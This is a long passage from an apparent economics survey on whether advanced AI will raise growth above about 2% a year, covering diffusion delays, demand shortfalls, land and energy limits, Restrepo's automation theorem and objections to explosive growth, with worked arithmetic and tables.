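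The delay came from the design of the factories. A single large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and all the belts ran at the same speed. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and arranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan says this took 40 years, partly because it also required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws. He thinks selling AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for employees repeats the early factory owners' mistake.

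Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around AI, so output falls to 90 units. The redesign is a valuable investment, but statisticians do not count it as output, so they record a 10% fall in productivity. The next year all 100 employees return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start.

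The J-curve can explain only a limited gap between true and measured growth. Suppose the economy were really growing at 4% a year while the statistics showed 2%. After five years, uncounted investment would have to equal about 9% of true output, which is a lot but perhaps conceivable. After twenty years it would have to equal about a third, which is not believable. So mismeasurement can explain a few disappointing years, but if measured growth is still 2% in the 2040s, the large gains will not have happened yet.

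In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for "general purpose technology", the economist Robin Hanson expects AI to take decades to noticeably change GDP growth or the share of people in work. Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to produce their economic benefits, he says, because firms had to reorganise their processes and build other things to go with them. Hanson was an AI researcher during an earlier boom and says he was gullible about it. He quotes Andrew McAfee, who expects faster effects this time because generative AI spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that easy access and an ordinary-language interface are only a small part of creating economic value.

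Hanson says he doesn't need to follow the technical details to see the big picture. That is reasonable if AI, like the electric motor, depends on people to redesign workplaces around it. But AI might be able to do at least some of the redesigning itself.

### The arithmetic of partial use

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the full version of the Anthropic model. To a first approximation, the gain in total factor productivity is the product of the share of tasks affected, the level of use, the gain per task and labour's share of income. The crude version multiplies only the first three.

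The calculation includes labour's share of income, which is 60%, because the model measures tasks by the wages people earn for them. In the middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of that work, and the logarithmic gain is 0.45, or about 57% more output for the same cost. The result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same kind of calculation to produce the best-known low estimate, that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His inputs came from early experiments with AI assistants for writing and customer service, so the estimate is weak evidence about systems that can work alone for hours. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, the gain is about the same size but arrives by 2030.

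| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | More than double |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
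| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises more than productivity because firms also add machines and buildings. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed almost 11,000 US adults, whose median answers lead to results close to those in the substantial scenario.

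Slow adoption would reduce the rise in productivity by 2030 from about 14% to about 5%, by the same multiplication, if AI had the extreme scenario's abilities and gains but the modest scenario's level of use. Narayanan and Kapoor predict something close to this, with very capable systems that organisations have hardly begun to use well. The other two-thirds of the gain would arrive as use caught up.

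The model probably understates the effects of rapid AI improvement, because it leaves out advances in robotics and any further automation that results from AI-assisted research. But even in its modest scenario, use doubles from 10% to 20% of the work AI can affect between mid-2026 and 2030. That would be fast if the last stage takes decades.

### How long is the diffusion gap?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, estimates the delay in *My AI Opinions*. He defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

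Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most of them. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure he considers, including the revenue of the companies that sell it, so he halves the estimate to about ten years. He gives some chance to a longer gap, almost entirely because of regulation. But he notes that regulators delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. Some jobs need no government approval, and he expects AI's success in those to persuade regulators to allow it in others.

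He expects a shorter gap mainly because AI can help install itself. Companies that wanted computers had to find technicians, security experts and specialist software, whereas advanced AI could start connecting itself to a company's systems the day after the company signs a contract, and even plan staff training. *Lab vs. Life* adds that AI might adapt to existing jobs, while firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. It also suggests that start-ups, or countries with few rules, could adopt AI quickly and drive slower competitors out of business.

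This is a serious objection to the electrification precedent, because much of the reorganisation that took decades was thinking work. An AI that can do most thinking work should be able to map a company's processes, write the connecting software and draft new procedures. It would also shorten the dip in the J-curve, since the firm would need fewer employees for the redesign. But AI cannot grant itself a licence to practise medicine or decide who pays when it makes a mistake. Managers may also refuse to carry out a good plan that abolishes their departments. New firms can compete without those managers' agreement, but they must obey the same laws. A gap of several decades is therefore hard to defend in lightly regulated office work, but still plausible in medicine or government.

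Closing the diffusion gap would not by itself transform the economy. Jones and Tonetti estimated that unlimited AI for all cognitive work would make today's economy only about 18% larger before workers retrain and firms add machines. Alexander expects much more because he thinks AI will keep improving while it spreads. He gives even odds that AI will surpass the best human experts in most fields within four years of being able to do most knowledge jobs, so he thinks this will probably happen before the gap closes. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs in 2031 and has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP rises almost vertically soon afterwards.

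Alexander's estimates leave a 50% chance that the gap lasts more than ten years, but he does not say how much of that is the chance that it never closes. He declines to give a 75% figure because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then, which is consistent with his expectations about superhuman AI.

### When slow becomes absent

Until its effects appear, a slow transformation looks just like no transformation. When asked by supporters of *AI 2027* what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be much like 2025. Someone who expected AI never to transform the economy would say the same. Korinek and colleagues observe that AI's muted effects on jobs so far fit both their modest scenario and the start of a more extreme one. Their three scenarios begin from the same point in mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between them appears after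 2027.

Slow transformation and untransformative AI differ in their long-run outcomes. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. The post argues that, if so, "normal" is the wrong word. A defender of untransformative AI has to claim that some of the barriers are permanent, or that the work they protect will always be essential.

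A long enough delay can mean no transformation, because the same total gain raises growth less when it is spread over more years. The figures below are simple arithmetic and assume the gain comes at a steady rate on top of ordinary growth.

| Total gain from AI | Extra annual growth over 20 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1.5 times as high | 2.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
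| 3 times | 5.6 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 times | 12.2 points | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |

Since the industrial revolution, living standards in advanced economies have risen by about 1.5% a year. If AI must add at least that much to count as transformative, it would have to triple living standards within about 74 years, or raise them by 50% within about 27. A delay of "decades" is therefore compatible with transformation if the eventual gain is large, but not if it is modest. Thirty years with little gain from AI followed by ten years of very fast growth would still be a late transformation, whatever the average over the forty years.

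Electrification is good evidence that transformation can be delayed, but it also counts against expecting faster growth afterwards, because growth in the leading economies did not settle at a higher rate once factories had reorganised. If AI's gains likewise only replace those of earlier technologies, the economy could reorganise completely without growing any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor can call that transformative, since they care about how people work and live, but in terms of growth it would be untransformative AI.

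Narayanan also wants people to keep control of AI permanently. He compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who direct a machine that does the lifting. He thinks it would be dystopian for AI to own and run companies, even if the AI were well behaved. If supervision is essential and only people may do it, it is a weak link, and long-run growth depends on how quickly people get better at supervising. Output could rise enormously if one person could eventually oversee a thousand times as much work as today, but it would rise much less if each decision needed careful human attention.

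Hanson thinks transformative AI will probably come eventually, but that falling populations might halt innovation first, which is another way a delay could become permanent. A technology may need several decades of reorganisation, and the longer that takes, the more chances there are for something to interrupt it.

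## The view that growth can stay ordinary even after full automation

The routes to untransformative AI described so far all leave some essential work to people. In another group of arguments, AI can do all the work and firms use it everywhere without restriction, yet output per person still grows by about 2% a year. The proposed reasons are too few customers, too little land and energy, ideas that get harder to find, and statistics that don't capture the gains.

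In most growth models, full automation raises growth above its ordinary rate. It is fairly easy to find reasons why growth would not explode, but much harder to find one that would keep it as low as 2% a year.

### Too few customers

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten of each a day and no more. Self-operating nets put the fishers out of work, but they can pick coconuts instead, and output rises. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers now earn nothing, so they buy nothing, and the owners buy only 200 items a day, though the machines could produce 10,000.

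*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) puts a similar worry into a growth model. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and also describes the model in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. The mechanism has four steps.

1. AI takes over a task, and income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI.
2. Workers spend most of their income on goods and services, while owners put more of theirs into further AI. Investment becomes a larger share of output and consumption a smaller one.
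3. A firm that wants to automate the next task has to pay now and earn the money back from later sales. If it expects the consumer market to shrink, it expects a lower return.
4. Eventually the return no longer covers the cost. Firms stop innovating and automating, although the technology would let them continue.

In the BIS simulation of this case, growth first rises above its historical rate of 2% and later falls below it, so automation stops partway. People keep some tasks because no firm expects to profit from automating them, even though machines could do them and people would let them.

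The same model can produce ordinary growth, a limited boost or explosive growth, depending on how many tasks AI can take over and how much innovation relies on consumer spending. The latter matters most, because if robot makers, chip makers and power companies can earn enough by selling to one another, a shrinking consumer market does little to stop them. The BIS adds that the outcome also depends on how quickly competition cuts AI firms' profit margins and how soon their products become obsolete, and it treats all of these factors as uncertain.

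*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why firms may replace their workers even if they see the danger of lost consumer spending. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages, but most of the spending its former workers cut would have gone to other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for firms as a group, and better AI makes the problem worse.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds that the highest-earning fifth of Americans account for about 59% of consumer spending, and that many of them do the kind of office work AI is best at. In Chen's model, the spiral of lost jobs and lost sales stops by itself if new tasks for people appear quickly enough. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast.

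#### How far wages would have to fall

Imas calculates when output would shrink. In the simplest version there is no investment, and firms produce only what people buy. People buy a baseline amount whatever they earn, plus a fraction of their income, so

output = baseline ÷ (1 − average fraction of income spent).

Suppose wages are 60% of income, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20 cents. The average fraction spent is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If baseline spending is 38, output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts wages to 5% of income and lowers prices by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. The average fraction spent falls to 0.235, and output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

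The result depends heavily on that small rise from 38 to 40. Rearranging the same formula gives the share of income workers must keep for output not to fall.

| Rise in baseline consumption as prices fall | Output falls if workers' share of income drops below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| More than about 111% | Output never falls |

If cheap goods lead people to want twice as much, wages can almost vanish without shrinking the economy, but even a modest shift of income away from workers is enough to shrink it if people want hardly anything more. Imas thinks people will keep finding new things to want, as earlier generations did with air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, and suggests that wealthy owners might buy life extension.

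Low spending by owners is the better-supported half of the argument. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of capitalised AI profit (profit that appears as higher asset values) raises consumer spending by only about 1.6 cents. That is far below Imas's 20 cents, though his figure is for income, not wealth.

Firms can borrow owners' savings to invest, so Imas adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. After wages collapse, firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at 100. Interest rates would have to fall a long way to make that worthwhile, and if they cannot fall far enough, output drops to about 37.

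Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, are more hopeful about central banks. They agree that AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, but find that expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. The disagreement is mostly about whether interest rates have room to fall. In the BIS simulation, the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance rises at first and only later drops below its old level, so central banks would have the least room to cut rates when they needed to.

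Governments could also give people the income to buy what machines make. Imas favours a national investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. Nobody could sell their shares in the national fund. Capital Economics, a consultancy, also points out that if AI displaces insurers and travel agents, their former customers have more money to spend on other things.

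Imas concludes that AI could weaken demand enough to push growth towards the low end of current forecasts, but probably not enough to shrink the economy, which would take nearly total automation, satisfied consumers and passive governments all at once. A lack of customers could in principle hold growth at 2% or less. But nothing about weak demand would make growth settle at 2%, and for growth to stay that low, a government would have to tolerate idle factories and poor citizens for decades when it could simply send people money.

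#### Too little saving

An automated economy could also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement and those savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer new programmers. Wages fall, so the young save less and the stock of machines and buildings shrinks.

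In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while wages fall by 25% and the capital stock by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to respond. This mechanism also conflicts with the shortage of customers, because it depends on people saving too little, while a shortage of customers depends on them saving too much.

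### Too little land and energy

Under full automation, firms can manufacture labour, so the inputs they cannot multiply at will are land, energy and raw materials. Chips are made in factories, so a chip shortage should end once firms have built more factories, unless those factories run short of power or materials.

The AI boom is already short of power. The BIS reports growing bottlenecks in electricity, grid equipment and advanced chips, and says demand for computing is pushing up electricity prices. The five largest cloud companies plan to spend more than a trillion dollars on AI over 2025 and 2026, and some of that spending has to wait for grid connections. But the BIS describes these shortages as temporary. They show that a lack of power can delay AI by some years, but not that it can limit the economy permanently.

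To limit growth permanently, an input has to be both fixed and important. Suppose fixed inputs earn a constant share λ of all income, firms can build everything else, and total factor productivity grows at a rate g. If machines grow as fast as output, then growth = g + (1 − λ) × growth, which gives

growth = g ÷ λ.

With g at 1% a year, the formula gives these rates.

| Share of income earned by fixed inputs | Long-run growth |
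|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% |

Labour is the fixed input today and earns about 60% of income. With that share, the formula gives growth of 1.7% per person, close to the actual rate in rich countries. For growth to stay near 2% after full automation, land and energy would have to earn almost as large a share of income as labour does now, and they currently earn much less.

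If the elasticity of substitution between machines and fixed inputs such as land and energy is below 1, those inputs increasingly limit output as machines multiply, and their owners collect a growing share of income. Growth then slows towards the rate at which AI learns to get more out of each hectare and kilowatt-hour. It could well end up near 2%, but only after machines had become plentiful enough to make land and energy scarce, and by then the economy would be much larger than today's.

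It is hard to estimate how much larger the economy could get before reaching physical limits, and people who cite those limits rarely try. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries several thousand times as much power as people use. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would be a thousand times higher after about 26 years. A limit set by sunlight would therefore end explosive growth within a working lifetime, but would not prevent it from happening.

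Restrepo (2025) shows most directly how physical limits could matter sooner. In his model of an economy where AI can do all valuable work, output grows as fast as computing power. If electricity shortages held the growth of computing power to 2% a year, output would grow at 2% too. For growth to stay that low, the shortages would have to last indefinitely, even though AI could design the power stations and robots could build them. If they lasted because towns refused planning permission, the obstacle would be people's refusal, and the result would be untransformative AI in the strict sense.

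### Ideas that get harder to find

Jones supports his expectation of modest growth with a chart of US income per person since 1870. It shows the same steady trend that Davidson points out, with growth of about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Jones adds that many of these inventions automated parts of research, through better instruments and equipment, and growth still stayed at about the same rate. AI may be just the next such invention, needed to keep the trend going.

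The usual explanation is that the easy discoveries come first. Jones and Tonetti use an estimate that implies ideas grow only about a third as fast as research effort, so research effort must grow by about 6% a year for ideas to grow by 2%. Rich countries have managed this partly by training more and more scientists, which cannot go on forever. Once the number of scientists can no longer grow fast enough, AI could supply the extra effort, in which case it would maintain the old growth rate without raising it.

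This story holds only if AI's research effort grows at about the same pace as the human effort it replaces. By the same estimate, ideas would grow by about 9% a year if AI's research effort grew by 30% a year, and by about 27% a year if it doubled every year. Since firms can copy software and buy more chips, growth of 6% a year in AI's research effort would be surprisingly slow.

The economist Matt Clancy makes the same historical case in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, but he grants that growth could accelerate again, since it sometimes has before.

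The 150-year record is good evidence about how machines that help people think affect growth, but much weaker evidence about machines that replace human thinking, because people remained in charge of research after every invention on Jones's chart. The chart also begins after the industrial revolution, so it leaves out an earlier change in growth.

Growth also depends less on new ideas once machines do everything. If machines can copy themselves, output can grow quickly with the ideas people already have. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would cause the transformation by itself, while automating research would speed it up but might not be enough to cause it.

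Slow progress in ideas could hold growth at 2% only if some input is also fixed. In the formula for fixed inputs, if land and energy earn 10% of income, growth is 2% when total factor productivity rises by 0.2% a year. That is a fifth of the typical rate, even though the economy would have far more researchers than today's.

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests that a shortage of ideas may never have been the main limit on growth. Citing work by Fort and coauthors, it argues that millions of new geniuses might not produce a productivity boom if other trends are holding firms back. One such trend may be that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest. This is a reason to doubt that more research would quickly raise output, but it applies best to an economy that is slow to adopt AI, and full automation assumes that firms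 have already adopted it.

### Gains that GDP misses

Growth might also be fast but not appear in the statistics. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) reports the Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence's warning that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the data.

GDP values goods and services at what buyers pay for them. Suppose a family spends $1,000 a year on a tutor, switches to a free AI tutor that is just as good, and spends the money on restaurant meals. The family spends the same amount but now gets both the lessons and the meals. Statisticians would record this gain if they treated the AI tutor as the same service at a price of zero, but would miss it if they treated the AI tutor as a separate free product.

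GDP can also miss the value of better health. Jones suggests that AI research might give people several decades of extra healthy life. GDP would include the price of the drugs but not the value of the extra years. The uncounted investment behind the productivity J-curve eventually appears as higher output, but the value of an extra year of life or a free tutor may never appear in GDP.

Some gains fail to raise GDP even when GDP is measured correctly. Imas notes that the real price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. Lighting became a tiny part of GDP, which is reasonable because a room that is already bright gains little from more light.

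Mismeasurement would have to be enormous to hide explosive growth. If living standards rose by 10% a year while measured GDP per person rose by 2%, then after 20 years the statistics would capture less than a quarter of what people had. An error that large is conceivable for advice, entertainment and medicine, but not for houses, cars and furniture, which people buy at market prices and which full automation would also make plentiful. Mismeasurement could perhaps hide a few percentage points of growth and make the figures look ordinary, but actual growth would still be unusually fast.

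GDP can also mislead in the opposite direction. Chen uses "Ghost GDP" for the gap that opens when output grows faster than workers' total income. Measured GDP could then grow 2% while most people's incomes fall. In slides for a 2026 talk, Korinek draws the human and AI economies as parallel and treats the AI economy as something to measure separately, which would make it easier to see how much of the growth reaches people.

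### Jobs, wages and prices

An economy that keeps growing at 2% because people do essential work is very different from one that grows at 2% without them.

| | Untransformative AI | Full automation with ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Most adults work, increasingly in tasks AI does not do | Production needs few people or none |
| Wages | Rise roughly in line with output | Tend towards the cost of a machine that does the same work |
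| Workers' share of income | Large | Falls towards zero |
| Price of human services | Rises relative to other prices | Falls as machines provide them |
| Price of land and energy | No particular pressure beyond data centres' demand | Rises if these are what limits growth |

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models both kinds of economy. Where human thinking remains essential, AI's share of income and the inequality it causes first rise and then fall towards their earlier levels, because AI becomes abundant while people remain scarce. Once AI can replace people entirely, income from both labour and AI services becomes negligible compared with income from capital. This suggests that the lasting gains go to the owners of hardware more than to the sellers of software.

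In the BIS simulation, the shortage of customers stalls automation, so workers keep more of their income than they do in a growth explosion, though less than under ordinary growth. Interest rates end up lower than before AI, and inflation is weak.

For workers, ordinary growth after full automation may be worse than explosive growth. Restrepo finds that once AI can do all the work, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of GDP goes to zero. Wages can still rise as that share shrinks if output grows fast enough, so Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall. If output per person grew by 2% a year while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 6% over 30 years, output per person would be 1.8 times today's but the average wage would be 82% lower. Output per person would have to grow by about 8% a year to keep the average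 wage at today's level.

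## The view that the scenario contradicts itself

Some people reject the assumption, shared by the explanations for ordinary growth so far, that very capable AI and a familiar economy could coexist for decades. They argue that AI that can do most thinking work could also work out how to get past whatever holds it back, and that many people would profit from letting it. The definitions allow AI to be advanced but untransformative, so their objection is that the scenario would be unstable rather than contradictory.

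On the bluntest version of this view, only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress stops, because of a technical barrier or because people decide to stop it, or AI surpasses people and the world changes beyond recognition. Forecasts in between tend to treat AI as a tool for speeding up research. For example, some animal welfare campaigners expect AI to solve the technical problems of growing meat from cells, but expect farm lobbies to keep getting the product banned. But a general intelligence could also plan campaigns, draft laws and negotiate, so it would be odd if technology advanced rapidly while politics stayed as it is in 2026.

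It is fair to object to scenarios in which AI revolutionizes only some parts of society. But that doesn't mean politics would change in any particular direction. Interest groups such as the farm lobby would have AI too, and being able to write a good law doesn't give anyone the authority to pass it.

### If AI could do the job, firms would hire it

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, applies the argument to hiring. Companies hire people all the time, and he thinks AI that really matched a knowledge worker would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and documents within minutes and pick up the skills of every other AI employee there. Hiring a person is also risky because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a company could run another copy of an AI that had already done the job well. Patel borrows a comparison from the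 AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy immediately and that AI with the same abilities would too.

Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel expects that companies would spend trillions on AI if it could replace them. In December 2025 he estimated that AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times too low for that. He concludes that the models lack essential abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job, and he dismisses slow diffusion as an explanation, calling it "cope". He describes a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. But nobody would build a separate training programme for every such chore in every laboratory, while a human assistant can learn the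 chore from a few corrections.

If Patel is right, weak uptake shows that advanced AI has not arrived yet. He expects it within a decade or two, with explosive effects. Revenue would also be a rough gauge of AI's ability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that revenue at leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing severalfold each year. If it tripled every year, it would close a ten-thousandfold gap in a little over eight years.

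The comparison with immigrants also counts against Patel's argument. However good a foreign surgeon is, she needs a visa and a licence before she can operate, and getting them can take years. Patel infers from weak uptake that AI lacks the necessary ability. That inference is strong where companies are free to replace their staff, as in marketing or software, but weak where someone has to grant permission.

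### Restrepo's theorem

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, states the argument most exactly. He divides all valuable work into bottleneck work and accessory work. A task is bottleneck work if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, logistics, science and national security. Accessory work, which he calls "supplementary", can stay at a fixed amount and a moderate price while output grows without limit. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

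People or computers can do each task:

amount of a task done = human labour + computing power ÷ α,

where α is the computing power that replaces one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that total computing power keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he counts energy along with computing power, and assumes that computers can control the necessary machines. He treats the human touch in the same way, as something that enough computing power could make up for. He imagines an AI therapist who never tires, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour.

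From these assumptions he proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. The reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose only people do some bottleneck task. There are only so many people, so the amount of it is limited.
2. Computing power keeps growing, and machines do more and more of everything else.
3. Either output stalls, in which case extra computing power elsewhere becomes almost worthless, or output keeps growing and the bottleneck task becomes ever more valuable.
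4. Replacing a person at that task takes a finite amount of computing power. In both cases, moving that much computing power to the task eventually adds more output than it costs elsewhere.

Nothing similar forces firms to automate accessory work. If plenty of people already do it cheaply, computing power may always have better uses. Restrepo suggests that large parts of the labour market could therefore stay as they are while AI works on things like fusion energy and defence against asteroids.

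This economy would resemble untransformative AI only in that its jobs would be familiar. Output would grow as fast as computing power, and faster if AI also did research. If ideas grow a third as fast as research effort, the value Jones and Tonetti use, Restrepo's formula implies that output grows a third faster than computing power. Output could be growing 30% a year while many people still worked as cooks and musicians.

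The theorem describes where the economy ends up but not when it gets there. Restrepo allows for a period in which people know how to automate a task but computing power is too scarce to make it worthwhile, and advanced AI could have little effect during that time. On recent trends, the period would be short. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would match the world's 3.6 billion or so workers in about seven years. If the brain instead performs 10^18 computations a second, the top of Restrepo's range, matching them would take about 15 years.

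Restrepo also assumes that the economy uses people and computing power in whatever way produces the most output, so nobody in his model forbids a machine to do a job. His theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks some work will merely be hard to automate, but it does little to weaken the claim that laws will reserve work for people.

### One physical task that machines cannot do

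In the short preprint *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) challenges the assumption that α is finite for every task. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers need far less computation for logic and mathematics than for seeing, walking and handling objects. Bara supposes that α is infinite for at least one essential physical task, so that no amount of computing power can replace the person doing it. In his main example, workers permanently keep a fixed share of income for physical work, whereas in Restrepo's model their share falls to zero.

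This protects workers' share of income, but it does not keep growth ordinary. In Bara's model,

growth = (1 − p) × growth of computing power + p × (growth of the workforce + growth of workers' productivity),

where p is physical work's share of income. If p is one-half and neither the workforce nor its productivity grows, computing power that grows by 20% a year still raises output by about 10% a year.

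Fixed income shares imply a σ of exactly 1, but a single physical task can hold back the whole economy only if σ is below 1. Even then, machines eventually take over any essential task with a finite α. Avoiding the conclusion of Restrepo's theorem on technical grounds therefore requires both a σ below 1 and an essential task with an infinite α.

Probably no physical task has an infinite α, since human bodies do all of them with modest amounts of energy. A finite but enormous computing requirement would only delay automation. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as thinking work. With computing power growing at about 22% a year, machines take over thinking work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every ten months, they would take over physical work after only 22 years.

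The dates in Bara's example mean little, because it has only about half a million full-time workers and assumes the world can do only 10^22 computations a year. Nvidia's chips can do about that many in a second, according to the estimate Trammell and Korinek cite. But the example shows that any delay due to cost depends heavily on how fast computing power grows.

### Rising wages make robots worthwhile

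Trammell and Korinek give another reason why cost is a weak barrier. Full automation can arrive even if robots never improve. As an economy accumulates ordinary machines and buildings, workers become more productive and more expensive, until a robot that replaces a worker is a better investment than another machine for the worker to use. In their model this happens when

capital per worker > price of a robot × k ÷ (1 − k),

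where k is capital's share of income before there are robots. If k is one-third, robots become worthwhile once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, which is about $424,000 per worker. By simple arithmetic, a robot that could fully replace an average worker, and lasted as long as other equipment, would be worth building at any price below about $850,000. A robot costing ten times that would become worth building after about 116 years if capital per worker grew by 2% a year and the price never fell, or after about 18 years if the price also fell by 10% a year. So anyone who defends untransformative AI on the grounds that robots are expensive must assume that they will stay extremely expensive.

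New kinds of work have often replaced the work machines took over, but Trammell and Korinek do not expect this to continue after full automation. People have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of those abilities could do any new task a person could do.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* assumes that AI can do most or all work, and assesses nine reasons why growth might still not reach 30% a year.

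| Objection | Would it block explosive growth? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to last for decades, possibly worldwide, against enormous incentives |
| Shortage of land, energy or other inputs | Unlikely | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly seventyfold |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | The transition would take 30–40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains |
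| AI that does not reliably do what people want | Unlikely | This would have to leave about a quarter of tasks to people, with σ near one-third |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Adding digital workers could be enough without new ideas |
| Gains that statistics miss | Unlikely | Counting free online content would have added about 0.03 points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014 |
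| Preference for human-made goods | Very unlikely | Output could rise eightfold even if people insisted on human work for a quarter of tasks |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them turned labour into something that investment can multiply |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | The economy is still very far from them |

Keeping growth below 30% is easier than keeping it at 2%, so each objection is even less likely to produce an unchanged economy by itself. The nine objections together have a larger chance of doing so, although their overlap limits how much larger. The paper puts the odds of explosive growth this century, given such AI, at about even, and calls any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. The remaining probability covers everything from stagnation to growth of 25% a year, and most of that range would still be transformative.

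The paper gives little evidence for its conclusion about regulation. It predicts that controls on AI will resemble those on nuclear weapons, which spread anyway, more than those on nuclear power. It also notes that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and that smuggling had made the bans futile by the 1840s. But England was trying to keep other countries from getting machines that it used freely itself, so the failure of its bans is weak evidence about whether a country could restrict AI at home.

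The argument from digital workers depends on their price. The paper estimates that the hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year without any new ideas. The $15,000 excludes robot bodies, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. Adding $100,000 per worker to the same formula cuts growth to about 7%. If the machines also lost 5% of their value each year, growth would be about 2%.

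These last two figures come from simple arithmetic on the paper's formula, and they hold only while technology doesn't improve and robots don't get cheaper. Even so, they describe an economy in which robots are well worth building and growth looks ordinary for a while.

### How many tasks AI could take over

The weak-link formula also provides a test of consistency. If machines make a share β of today's human tasks free and unlimited, and workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of (1−β)^(1/(σ−1)). To keep that gain below a factor of G, the share must satisfy

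β < 1 − G^(σ−1).

The table shows the largest share of tasks that AI could take over. The last column uses the corresponding formula for workers who cannot change jobs. All the figures come from simple arithmetic, not from any paper's estimates.

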